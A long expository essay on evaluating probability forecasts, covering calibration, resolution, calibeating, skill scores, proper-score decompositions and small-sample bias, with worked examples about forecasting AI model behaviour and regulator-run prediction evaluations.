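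Foster and Hart think "forecasting" is the wrong word for this and suggest "backcasting", because the procedure predicts nothing and only improves the calibration of the past record. They also think this makes famous calibrated records less mysterious. The election and sports site FiveThirtyEight had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events by June 2019, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart claim only that calibration shouldn't surprise anyone when it is this easy to achieve, not that such forecasters hedge on purpose.

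The theorem also weakens the defence of calibration that relies on checking it within groups. If an auditor says she will check long and short tasks separately, a forecaster can run one copy of the procedure on the long tasks and another on the short ones. As long as the yes answers come in no particular order, the copies' forecasts will settle near 0.6 and 0.1. The forecaster then matches B's resolution, but all the knowledge behind it came from the auditor's choice of groups.

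The procedure works only if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Someone who has to answer a hundred questions about an unreleased model in one go can't use it, and would have to know at least the base rate to be calibrated. Even with feedback, Hart's bound guarantees only that the calibration gap over a hundred forecasts will be no more than about 0.2. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust calibration in a long series with feedback, but a much weaker reason to distrust it in a short record that someone fixed in advance.

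### Knowledge shows in the sorting

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that nobody should test experts by calibration alone. In their example, rainy and sunny days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the sunny ones. He is miscalibrated, but he distinguishes the rainy days from the sunny ones perfectly and has a better Brier score, 0.0625.

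Suppose that rain usually comes in two-day spells. A forecaster who has noticed this puts days after the first wet day of a spell in one group and days after the second in another. It rains on 90% of the days in the first group and 10% in the second, so the variance of the outcomes within each group is only 0.09. Foster and Hart therefore measure expertise by the refinement score, which depends only on how the forecaster groups the days.

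Correcting a forecast's numbers takes only a routine check, but sorting cases better takes a discovery. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper illustrates this with a remark about embarrassment. If a statistician's predictions would improve a lot if he used the ratio of two variables that nobody had thought of combining, they say, people would call this a great scientific result and wouldn't blame him for having missed it. If his predictions would improve a lot when multiplied by three, people would ask whether he had looked at them at all.

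However, Foster and Hart recommend ranking experts by the whole Brier score, not the refinement score, and they call calibration a useful property of forecasts. Someone who requires resolution first goes further than they do.

### Correcting the numbers as outcomes come in

If sorting is the hard part, a user will want to keep an expert's sorting and fix his numbers. Recalibration does this after the fact, using frequencies that nobody knew when the forecasts were made. Foster and Hart show how to do it as each forecast is made. Each time the expert states a number, their method replaces it with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when he stated that number. They call this "calibeating", because in the long run the corrected forecasts beat the expert's Brier score by the amount of his calibration error.

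Forecaster C says 1 on 40 of the hundred questions. Suppose the first five of these come out yes, no, yes, yes, no. The first time there is no record, so the corrected forecast can stay at 1. After that it is the share of yes answers so far, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.6 for the next five questions. By the end, 24 of the 40 answers are yes, so C's 1 has become 0.6. In the same way C's 0 has become 0.1, and the corrected forecasts now match B's. Because the early corrections are rough, the corrected forecasts will score about 0.17 on average if the yes answers fall at random within each group, compared with 0.15 for B, 0.21 for A and 0.22 for C uncorrected. The method uses C's numbers only to group the questions, so it would turn D's forecasts into B's too.

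Foster and Hart prove that the corrected Brier score exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most

m(ln t + 1)/t

where t is the number of forecasts and m is the number of different values the expert uses. C uses two, so the bound is 0.11 after 100 forecasts, 0.016 after 1,000 and 0.002 after 10,000. C's calibration error is 0.07, so if it stays at that level, the correction is certain to pay off after about 180 forecasts. A small change makes the bound four times smaller. The user starts each value's record with half a "yes" in one imaginary case, so that the first corrected forecast is 0.5. After that there is little left to gain, because Foster and Hart also prove that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than (ln t)/t.

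These guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks, but the benchmark is only the best single number for each group over the whole record. If C's 1 meant a 90% chance in the first half of the record and a 30% chance in the second, the correction would only have to do about as well as a constant forecast of 0.6.

The factor m matters because a forecaster can get a perfect refinement score without any skill. If he gives a different number to each of a hundred questions, each group has only one case and his refinement score is 0, the best possible, even if he chose the numbers at random. Correcting along the way doesn't reward this, since a number he has never used before has no past frequency. Resolution is therefore easy to fake on a short record, much as calibration is easy to get on a long one.

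The corrected forecasts can also be miscalibrated. C's first six take five different values, and hardly any of those will match the frequency in its tiny group. Somebody could keep correcting the forecasts without end. Foster and Hart avoid this with a second method, which runs a separate copy of a randomised calibration procedure for each value the expert uses. Its forecasts are calibrated, up to the spacing of the allowed numbers, and in the long run they sort at least as well as the expert's. But this method needs a much longer record, because the error term above is multiplied by the number of values the new forecasts may take.

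### What the 2026 papers add

The same idea works for several experts, by looking up how often the event occurred on past occasions when they gave the same combination of forecasts. But ten experts with two possible forecasts each can produce 1,024 combinations, and any realistic record will have no data for most of them. Foster and Hart's more complicated methods avoided this problem, but their error still grew in proportion to the number of experts or its square root.

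In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduce the growth in error to the logarithm of the number of experts, so going from 10 experts to 100 adds no more error than going from 100 to 1,000. They correct each expert separately, then combine the results with a standard algorithm for learning whom to follow. The method relies on their proof that calibeating is equivalent to an older problem, in which a learner tries to do almost as well as the best constant forecast in hindsight. Any solution to that problem can be used to calibeat an expert by running one learner for each value the expert forecasts, and known limits on the older problem also apply to calibeating. For yes/no events, they also give a method that is itself calibrated and keeps the calibeating error within a constant factor of the smallest possible. Its calibration error shrinks more slowly with the length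 of the record than under Foster and Hart's method.

Everything above concerns particular scores, mostly the Brier score. Other proper scores matter because every decision based on a forecast defines one, which is the loss of the user who acts on it. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration carries over to every bounded proper score but calibeating doesn't.

The forecaster who says 0.5 on 60 questions and 0 on the other 40 shows why. He and B have the same Brier score, but B does much worse when we score them by the losses of the user whose safeguard costs 1 per question. She pays 100 with B's forecasts and only 60 with his, because his let her skip the safeguard on the 40 safe questions.

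The simple correction by past frequencies carries over to scores that change smoothly with the forecast, but not to every bounded score. A safeguard with a fixed threshold isn't smooth, because a tiny change in the forecast can flip the decision. Foster and Hart instead make the forecasts accurate within the joint groups, which combine the expert's value with the corrected value. They prove that this works for every bounded proper score, and that a user who acts on such forecasts loses nothing by ignoring the expert's originals.

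### Ordering forecasters by what they know

The example of B and the 0.5-and-0 forecaster suggests that a single number may not be able to show who knows more. DeGroot and Fienberg's refinement order allows for that, but it compares only calibrated forecasters. Their more general notion, sufficiency, also covers uncalibrated ones, and Bröcker extends it to events with more than two outcomes. Both notions test whether somebody could imitate one forecaster by adding noise to the other's forecasts. Bröcker pictures a forecaster with a large archive of a rival's past forecasts. He learns from it how often the rival says each number when he himself says, for example, 0.6, and then draws a number at random with those frequencies. If he is sufficient for the rival, the imitation gets the same expected score as the rival's own forecasts.

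Suppose a forecaster E uses B's groups but carelessly puts a random half of the 40 likely questions in with the unlikely ones. E then has 20 questions with a rate of 0.6 and 80 with a rate of about 0.225. If E states those rates, the resolution is 0.0225 and the Brier score is 0.1875. Anyone with B's forecasts could produce forecasts like E's by tossing a coin for each likely question, so B is sufficient for E. Bröcker proves that a sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other forecaster under every strictly proper score. The difference in resolution equals the average distance between their recalibrated forecasts, which for the Brier score is the mean squared difference. Here it is 0.0375, the gap between B's resolution of 0.06 and E's 0.0225.

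C is also sufficient for E, because C has the same groups as B. Yet C's Brier score of 0.22 is worse than E's. C is the better choice for someone who wants to hire the forecaster who knows more, but E is better for someone who has to act on the next forecast as it stands. Like refinement, the sufficiency ordering often cannot rank two forecasters. If one forecaster sorts requests to a model by length and another sorts them by language, they will usually know different things, and neither can imitate the other. Bröcker thinks it plausible that the ranking of such a pair depends on the score used.

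### What the sorting leaves out

A rule based only on resolution would rank D equal to B, even though D's labels mislead anyone who takes them at face value. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who arrives in a new city and hears the chance of rain. The locals have learned from experience which numbers mean they should take an umbrella, even if the numbers are badly off, but the traveller hasn't. If he knows that forecasts are calibrated everywhere, he can use his own threshold in any city. Otherwise, even a threshold he worked out on his first visit may fail on his second, because the numbers may mean something different by then.

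They also describe a large online retailer that used an old, uncalibrated model for years to forecast demand. The team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than the model suggested. When the retailer switched to a calibrated and much more accurate model, it lost money until the team, still used to the old forecasts, adjusted to the new ones.

Calibeating, which proponents of resolution say would have fixed the numbers automatically, can correct an expert's 0.7 only by using the outcomes of earlier 0.7s. An expert who uses 20 different values needs a record for each, and with 100 forecasts the simple bound comes to 1.12, which is worse than the worst possible Brier score. A developer with 20 forecasts about an unreleased model has no outcomes from that model, and would have to assume that the expert's numbers mean the same for it as for earlier models.

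How much weight resolution deserves therefore depends partly on how fast outcomes arrive. Someone who predicts a model's answers to single requests can run the model thousands of times and soon correct her probabilities, so she mainly needs to be good at separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Someone who predicts whether the next release will show some behaviour gets only one outcome per release, so her users have to act on her probabilities before she has enough outcomes to correct them.

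## The case for one overall score against a simple reference forecast

A forecaster who knows nothing can look good on calibration or resolution alone. On a long record he can become calibrated by hedging, and on a short one he can get a perfect refinement score by giving every question a different probability. Neither method gives a good Brier score. If the outcomes come in no particular order, the hedger ends up close to A's 0.21, and someone who picks a hundred random numbers between 0 and 1 scores about 0.33. This is a reason to rank forecasters by a full proper score, as Foster and Hart recommend, and to use calibration and resolution only to find out what went wrong. But a score of 0.15 means little by itself, so people compare it with the score of a simple forecast that needs no special knowledge.

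### The skill score

CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide for meteorologists, defines skill as a forecast's accuracy relative to such a reference forecast. The usual measure is

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (reference forecast's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. The most common reference is the base rate, whose Brier score is the uncertainty term. Putting the three parts of the Brier score into the formula gives

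skill score = (resolution − calibration error) / uncertainty

A forecaster beats the base rate exactly when its resolution exceeds its calibration error. B's skill score is 0.06/0.21, or 0.29. C's is (0.06 − 0.07)/0.21, or −0.05, so C's user would do better with the base rate. D scores −0.90 and A scores 0.

Using one overall score avoids the worst results of the other two views. A strict calibration requirement would reject B for saying 0.65 instead of 0.6, though that error lowers B's skill score only from 0.286 to 0.281. A ranking by resolution would rank D equal to B. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, objects that the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts, and that forecasters may often have to give up some of one property to gain more of the other. He proposes that they pursue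 both at once and let the score determine how much a gain in one is worth in terms of the other.

For the Brier score, the rate of exchange has a practical meaning. Imagine one user for every decision threshold t between 0 and 1, who loses t from a false alarm and 1 − t from a miss. If they all act on the same forecasts, their average loss is half the Brier score. C's score of 0.22 is worse than A's 0.21 because these users lose more on average when they act on C's forecasts. Some of them still do better with C, including the one in the earlier example whose safeguard cost 5.

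### The same split for other scores

The argument requires a proper score, but it doesn't have to be the Brier score. Bröcker proves that, for events with any finite number of outcomes, every strictly proper score splits into uncertainty, resolution and calibration error. He credits DeGroot and Fienberg with the yes/no case.

The proof uses two quantities. The entropy e(f) is the average score of someone who states f when the event occurs with frequency f. The divergence d(p, f) is the extra penalty for stating p instead. For the Brier score these are f(1 − f) and (p − f)². In a group with stated probability pₖ and observed frequency fₖ, the average score is therefore e(fₖ) + d(pₖ, fₖ). Someone who states the base rate b everywhere scores e(fₖ) + d(b, fₖ) in the same group, and e(b) over the whole record. So the average of e(fₖ) must be e(b) minus the average of d(b, fₖ), and

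score = e(b) − average of d(b, fₖ) + average of d(pₖ, fₖ)

The terms are uncertainty, resolution and calibration error, in that order. Bröcker works with expected scores, and Foster and Hart show that the split also holds for scores computed from an actual record.

The logarithmic score is the best-known alternative to the Brier score. It is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 0.5, two bits for 0.25, and infinite for 0. The four forecasters' scores, in bits, are as follows.

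| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.21 | infinite | infinite |
| D | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

C's logarithmic score is infinite because C claimed certainty and was wrong 22 times. Even if C had said 0.99 and 0.01, the score would be 1.47, far worse than A's, while the Brier score would put C only just behind A. The logarithmic score gives more weight to the imaginary users with thresholds near 0 or 1, who suffer most from misplaced confidence. It also separates B from the forecaster who says 0.5 on 60 questions and 0 on the other 40. Both have a Brier score of 0.15, but the second forecaster has a logarithmic score of 0.60 against B's 0.67 because he serves users with low thresholds better. The choice of score matters most for very rare behaviours,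 where any sensible forecast has tiny squared errors.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, accepts proper scores but rejects the skill score, partly because a skill score of 1 is usually unattainable. If a model's answers vary at random from run to run, with rates of 0.6 and 0.1 in the two groups, nobody can beat B, yet B's skill score of 0.29 wrongly suggests plenty of room for improvement. He also objects that the skill score is biased when there are few forecasts. In his example of two equally accurate forecasters of a quantity, the expected skill score over 20 forecasts is −0.11 instead of 0.

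He would report the plain difference between the two scores, which has neither problem. With the logarithmic score, the difference is also easy to interpret. B's advantage of 0.21 bits per question over A means that B gave the actual outcomes about 16% more probability on average (2^0.21 ≈ 1.16).

### What the forecaster has to beat

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that no proper score of the ordinary kind, averaged over separate forecasts, gives all ignorant forecasts the same score, which could then serve as zero. Someone who believes the probability is 0.3 must expect a better score for saying 0.3 than for saying 0.5, or the score would not be proper. So if the base rate is 0.3, a constant forecast of 0.3 beats a constant 0.5, although neither distinguishes one case from another. The same forecasts can therefore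 have positive skill against one ignorant reference and negative skill against another.

The table shows how much this matters for B and C. As before, the 40 likely questions concern long tasks and the 60 unlikely ones concern short tasks. The last three references are invented.

| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | B's skill score | C's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers between 0 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
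| Base rate of these questions (0.3) | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Previous model's overall rate (0.2) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Outsiders who say 0.5 for long tasks and 0.2 for short ones | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.38 |
| Previous model's rates by task length (0.5 and 0.1) | 0.154 | 0.03 | −0.43 |

Neither B nor C changed any forecasts. B looks very good compared with random numbers, but it is hardly better than someone who looked up how often the previous model did the same thing.

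Siegert sensibly recommends using as the reference whatever forecast people would fall back on if the forecaster's were unavailable, and he thinks the base rate is often a poor choice. His method computes the three parts from three scores, and any reference can replace the base rate. He tested it on forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score for quantities that is related to the Brier score. When he replaced the average climate with a forecast based on the previous year's temperature, resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. The calibration error stayed the same because it doesn't depend on the reference.

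For a new release of an AI model, the obvious reference forecast is the previous model's rate, which OpenAI uses as a comparison for its own forecasts of misbehaviour rates. This reference is harder to beat when the model has changed less. Another possible reference is the base rate of the questions themselves, but it isn't known until the outcomes are in. Jolliffe and Stephenson also point out that a skill score based on it is not proper, except in very large samples.

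Pooling different kinds of behaviour can also inflate a skill score. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so forecasters on each island can only go by its usual temperatures. Warm days are common on one island and rare on the other. When Hamill and Juras scored the two sets of forecasts together against the pooled base rate of 50%, they found positive skill, which grew as they made the islands' climates more different. They recommend a separate reference for each island. A developer who forecasts twenty kinds of misbehaviour could likewise get a positive score just by knowing that some kinds are more common than others, which almost anyone could say. With separate base rates for long and short tasks, B's skill score drops to 0. That score is fair if everybody already knew the two rates, but too harsh if B discovered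 them.

The wording of the questions can shift a pooled base rate. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, found this in a tournament with hundreds of questions on subjects from elections to disease, where the frequency of "the first listed answer" meant nothing. The same can happen with yes/no questions about a model. Suppose someone rewords 50 of the hundred questions from "will the model refuse?" to "will the model comply?", and 15 of those 50 had originally come out "yes". Now 50 of the hundred answers are "yes", so the base rate is 0.5 and the reference scores 0.25. B flips the affected probabilities and makes the same errors as before, but B's skill score rises from 0.29 to 0.40. Using the previous model's rates on the same questions as the reference avoids this problem, because those rates flip with the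 wording.

### Predicting test results before anyone runs the tests

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan proposes "prediction evaluations", which use forecasts to check how well developers understand their models. Developers test models before release, but users then put them in far more situations than any test covers. Chan reasons that someone who can't predict how a model will do on further tests probably can't predict how it will behave in the real world either.

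In Chan's example, a regulator must approve certain high-risk models before release. The regulator starts from the developer's own test results and builds a second set of similar tests with more varied inputs. The developer gets a detailed description of these tests and works in a monitored environment where she can't run them. She predicts, "yes" or "no", whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares her answers with the results. If she does little better than chance, which Chan puts at about 50% accuracy, the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

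A score of 50% is the right baseline for chance only if the developer guesses by tossing a coin or if half the answers are "yes". If 90% of the answers are "no", a developer who always says "no" is right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individual tests. A developer who is right 80% of the time then looks far better than chance but does worse than one who always says "no". *The "Climatology" Technique*, a set of course notes from Northern Vermont University, gives a similar example for Los Angeles, where it rains on one summer day in a hundred and a constant forecast of "no rain" is right about 99% of the time.

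Yes/no answers also discard information. If B had to answer this way, B would say "yes" to the 40 long tasks and "no" to the 60 short ones, which would match C's forecasts. The regulator couldn't distinguish a developer who knows the rates from one who is overconfident. Asking for probabilities and scoring them with a proper score would fix this with little extra work.

In an appendix, Chan suggests a better standard than 50%, requiring the developer to beat a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. If most tests of this kind come out "no", the group will probably guess that, so the developer will have to know something more, and the regulator doesn't need to know the base rate in advance. However, the standard then depends on who is in the group. The outsiders in the table guessed that long tasks were riskier,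 and that was enough to reduce B's skill score to 0.06. A regulator who wants to know what the developer has learned from her own tests should probably recruit people who know the field well and give them the same description of the new tests.

A pass mark can also reward a developer for misreporting her beliefs, even with a proper score. Suppose the control group forecasts 0.3 for every question, and the developer, who knows no more than they do, agrees. If she forecasts 0.3, she ties and fails. If she forecasts 0.25 throughout, she beats them whenever fewer than 27.5% of the answers are "yes", which happens almost 30% of the time over a hundred independent questions. The regulator can discourage this by requiring a clear margin or by making the consequences depend on the size of the gap.

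Underestimating what a dangerous model can do is usually worse than overestimating it, but Chan worries that penalising underestimates more heavily may teach developers to exaggerate. He suggests also grading the developer's reasoning, or penalising consistent overestimation. Another solution is to ask developers for probabilities, because the loss of a user who acts on a forecast is a proper score even when one mistake is much worse than the other. A regulator could score developers by the losses of users who act on even a low probability of danger, and developers would gain nothing by exaggerating.

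Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the effort. A developer who doubts her tests could just run more of them. And if nobody can predict test results much better than the control group can, that would be worth learning once, but scoring each developer would reveal little about how they differ.

### What one number hides

A and C have similar Brier scores, 0.21 and 0.22, but relabelling would help only C. To improve, A has to learn something about the model. A regulator who saw only their skill scores, 0 and −0.05, might conclude that both knew equally little.

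An overall score can still be decomposed to find out why it is bad. Pohle does this for the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Forecasts of inflation and growth were much less accurate for the next quarter than for the current one. He found no sign of miscalibration, so the cause was a loss of resolution, and relabelling the forecasts wouldn't have helped. The forecasters still clearly beat a standard statistical model, which suggests that the problem is hard rather than that they are bad at it. Pohle needed the decomposition to explain the drop in accuracy and the reference forecast to judge the forecasters' skill.

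Calibration and resolution also can't reverse the ranking given by the overall score. Merkle and Hartman note that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better on both. Estimates of calibration and resolution also depend on how the analyst recalibrates the forecasts, while the overall score does not. Siegert turned his 27 summers into yes/no forecasts of whether each would be warmer than the last. The Brier score was 0.139 either way, but the calibration error was 0.022 when he grouped the forecasts into five bins and 0.010 when he fitted a smooth curve.

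The method used to split the score can change the diagnosis. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) recommends a recalibration procedure that gives an exact split for every proper score. It merges neighbouring groups until the recalibrated probabilities never fall as the stated ones rise. Because the event happens less often in the groups where D states higher probabilities, the procedure would merge D's groups into one at 0.3. D's resolution would then be 0 instead of 0.06, and its calibration error 0.19 instead of 0.25. An analyst using this procedure would conclude that D lacks knowledge, while one using Murphy's method would conclude that D needs relabelling. Both would give D a Brier score of 0.40.

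The reply is weaker for a developer who has enough outcomes to recalibrate the forecasts. E has a higher skill score than C (0.11 against −0.05) but sorts the questions less well. Such a developer should rank the two by their recalibrated scores instead.

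## What a small record can show about each property

A developer can rank forecasters by their recalibrated scores only if she has enough outcomes to recalibrate with. In the worked example, the outcomes matched B's forecasts exactly, which real outcomes rarely do. Records of model behaviour are also often much shorter than the one in the example. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates, for example, cover 20 categories.

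Suppose B gets only 20 questions and says 0.6 on eight of them and 0.1 on the other twelve. B still knows the true rates, but 60% of eight is 4.8, which isn't a whole number, so the observed frequency in that group can't equal 0.6. An ordinary result would be six events among the eight questions and one among the twelve. B's calibration error would then be 0.009 instead of 0, and B's resolution would be 0.107 instead of 0.06. Chance makes both figures too high in most short records, as it does here.

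### Where the excess comes from

Let rₖ be the true rate in group k, meaning the frequency B would see over an endless supply of such questions. With nₖ cases, the observed frequency fₖ is right on average but has a variance of rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ. The squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency is therefore, on average,

(pₖ − rₖ)² + rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ

The calibration error weights each group by nₖ/N, so nₖ cancels in the second term. On average, the measured calibration error exceeds the true one by

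s = (1/N) Σ rₖ(1 − rₖ)

A group of 2 adds as much to s as a group of 2,000 with the same rate, because its frequency is noisier but has less weight. So s depends on the number of groups relative to the number of forecasts, not on the group sizes. For B, s is (0.24 + 0.09)/20 = 0.0165 with 20 questions and 0.0033 with 100. Although B is perfectly calibrated, a record of 20 questions will show a calibration error of 0.0165 on average.

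The same scatter pushes the groups' frequencies apart, which looks like skill at sorting. The excess in resolution is a little smaller, because the observed base rate moves with the groups' frequencies. It equals s − v, where v is the variance of the observed base rate:

v = (1/N²) Σ nₖrₖ(1 − rₖ)

The uncertainty term is too low by v on average. The three errors cancel in Murphy's formula, since s − (s − v) − v = 0. The Brier score is therefore unbiased however short the record is, and on average chance distorts only how the score divides into parts.

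For B, v is 0.0075 with 20 questions, so the average measured resolution is 0.069, not far above the true 0.06. The distortion is much worse for a forecaster who knows nothing and uses more forecast values. Suppose he spreads 20 forecasts evenly over five values unrelated to the outcomes, and the event occurs 30% of the time. His true resolution is 0. But s is 5 × 0.21/20 = 0.0525 and v is 0.21/20 = 0.0105, so his average measured resolution is 0.042, which is 70% of B's true resolution.

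Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, confirm that the standard split overestimates the calibration error and underestimates the uncertainty. They add that it can either overestimate or underestimate resolution. Underestimates can occur because chance often decides how many cases fall in each group, while the derivation above treats the group sizes as fixed. For example, a perfect forecaster who says only 0 and 1 has a measured resolution equal to the measured uncertainty, which is too low on average.

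The excess also affects audits that check calibration within groups. Suppose an auditor splits A's hundred questions into ten groups of ten that are unrelated to the model's behaviour. The calibration error within the groups will average 10 × 0.21/100 = 0.021, even though A's 0.3 is right for all of them. An auditor who tries many ways of splitting a short record is bound to find some that make a good forecaster look badly calibrated.

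### Recalibration promises too much

Bröcker warns in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition* that a short record makes recalibration look better than it is. This applies even to B, whose forecasts need no recalibration. B's expected score is 0.15. If an analyst replaces B's forecasts of 0.6 and 0.1 with the frequencies observed in a record of 20 questions, the expected score on those questions is 0.15 − 0.0165 = 0.1335, because the frequencies fit both the true rates and the noise in that record. If she uses the same frequencies on new questions, the expected score is 0.15 + 0.0165 = 0.1665, which is worse than if she had kept B's forecasts.

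C, who forecasts 1 and 0 for the same two groups, has a true calibration error of 0.07, so recalibrating C from 20 outcomes is worthwhile despite the noise. In general, recalibrating helps only when the true calibration error is larger than s. The measured calibration error alone doesn't show whether it is, because it includes s on average.

The problem is worst when there are almost as many groups as forecasts. In that case, Siegert suggests recalibrating with a smooth method such as logistic regression, because it doesn't estimate a separate frequency for every value.

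### Correcting the parts

Since s and v depend only on the rates and the group sizes, an analyst can estimate them from the record and remove them. Ferro and Fricker's corrected decomposition does this with

ŝ = (1/N) Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) · nₖ/(nₖ − 1)

v̂ = b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

The factor nₖ/(nₖ − 1) is needed because the variance calculated from a small sample is too low on average. The corrected calibration error is the measured one minus ŝ, the corrected resolution is the measured one minus ŝ plus v̂, and the corrected uncertainty is the measured one plus v̂. These corrections cancel, so the total stays the same. For B's record, with six events among the eight questions and one among the twelve, ŝ is 0.015 and v̂ is 0.012.

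| | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Measured on 20 questions | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.228 | 0.13 |
| Corrected | −0.006 | 0.104 | 0.239 | 0.13 |

Calibration error is a distance, so its true value cannot be negative, but a corrected estimate must sometimes be negative to average zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. For B, the estimate is negative in about 62% of records of 20. Rounding every negative value up to zero brings back some of the bias.

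The correction did little for resolution because it removes only the average effect of chance, not the luck in a particular record, and B's record happened to have a wide gap between the groups. Across records of 20, B's measured resolution has a standard deviation of about 0.05, nearly as large as the true value. The correction can also make an estimate noisier. For B's calibration error, it raises the standard deviation from about 0.017 to 0.019, a small increase compared with the bias of 0.0165 that it removes.

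Ferro and Fricker also show that no decomposition can be entirely unbiased. For example, when a group has only one case, its observed frequency fₖ is 0 or 1 whatever the true rate is. That makes fₖ(1 − fₖ) always 0, so the group's data can't be used to estimate how noisy fₖ is.

Many people report the average absolute gap between forecasts and frequencies instead of the squared one, and this has a similar bias. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this bias "folding". If the true gap is zero, the estimates fall on both sides of zero, and taking absolute values makes the negative ones positive. The average absolute gap is then about 0.8 standard errors instead of zero.

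They measured the effect with data on 40,830 heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. They fitted one model to 8,830 patients and another to only 500 of those, then checked both on samples of the remaining 32,000. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. For the corrected estimate, they scaled down all the observed gaps by one factor, chosen so that adding the noise back would give the average gap they saw.

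| Model and check | 500 patients | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 8,830, uncorrected | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Fitted to 8,830, corrected | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Fitted to 500, uncorrected | 1.94 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| Fitted to 500, corrected | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.58 |

The better model is the same in each column, but its measured gap is two-thirds smaller on the full sample than on 500 patients. A perfectly calibrated model would have shown a gap of 1.20 on 500 patients, so almost all of the better model's 1.30 was noise. The worse model's gap is more than three times as large as the better one's on the full sample, but only one and a half times as large on 500 patients. The correction recovers part of this difference. In simulations, it removed the most bias of the four methods that Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried, but it sometimes overcorrected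 and slightly increased the average error when a model really was miscalibrated.

If forecasts are equally good for two groups of patients, those for the smaller group will tend to look worse. Likewise, a developer's calibration would tend to look worse on rare kinds of request than on common ones, even if her forecasts were equally good for both.

Forecasts of how often a model does something have one more source of noise, because the developer has to estimate the rate by running the model. If the true rate is 0.6 and the developer runs the model ten times, a forecast of exactly 0.6 still has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4/10 = 0.024. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the estimated variance, which is m(1 − m)/(k − 1) for an observed rate m over k runs. This doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, since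 they all get the same deduction.

### Choosing the groups

B uses only two labels, so the grouping is obvious. Most forecasters use many values, and on a short record the choice of bins can affect the result more than the forecasts do. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plotted 92 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger. The diagrams differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. Putting equal numbers of forecasts in each bin made them hardly more stable, mainly because the same forecast value often occurred several times at the edge of a bin.

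Using more bins also tends to raise both parts of the score. When Stephenson and colleagues went from one bin to ten for their 4,928 sea temperature forecasts, the calibration error and the resolution both grew from zero. Some of this growth is real, since narrow bins can reveal differences that wide ones average away. But every extra bin also adds its own r(1 − r)/N to the excess, and in a record of 20 or 50 forecasts it is hard to tell the real growth from the excess.

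As a remedy, Dimitriadis and colleagues propose the procedure that merged D's two groups because the frequency fell as the stated probability rose. It requires no choices from the analyst, so two analysts with the same record get the same diagram.

Suppose the guesser says 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 four times each, and the event occurs 2, 1, 0, 2 and 1 times respectively, giving frequencies of 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.5 and 0.25. With a separate group for each value, his resolution is 0.035 and his calibration error is 0.065. The procedure merges the groups for 0.1 and 0.2 because the frequency falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The merged group has 3 events in 8 cases, which is still a higher frequency than the 0 in the next group, so the procedure adds that group too, giving 3 in 12, or 0.25. It also merges the last two groups, giving 3 in 8, or 0.375. His resolution is now 0.004 and his calibration error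 is 0.034, while his Brier score is still 0.24.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) prefer to recalibrate with a straight line fitted to the outcomes, partly because the merging procedure can still overfit (*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*). The table shows the average resolution estimated by each method for a guesser with 20 forecasts and an event rate of 0.3, whose true resolution is 0.

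| How the analyst recalibrates | Five values, four times each | 20 different values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frequency for each value | 0.042 | 0.200 |
| Merging neighbours | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Straight line | 0.011 | 0.011 |

A guesser who never gives the same forecast twice can appear to have resolution. Merging neighboring forecasts removes most of this false resolution. Fitting a straight line removes even more, but it misses curved patterns of miscalibration, such as forecasts that are too low in the middle of the range and right at both ends.

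The same calculation helps interpret the rain forecasts from Niamey. One of the statistical methods had a resolution of 0.030 after merging, and another had 0.056. Forecasts unrelated to the rain would have averaged about 0.011 over 92 days, so both methods' forecasts probably contained some information about the rain. Their calibration errors were almost identical, at 0.018 and 0.017.

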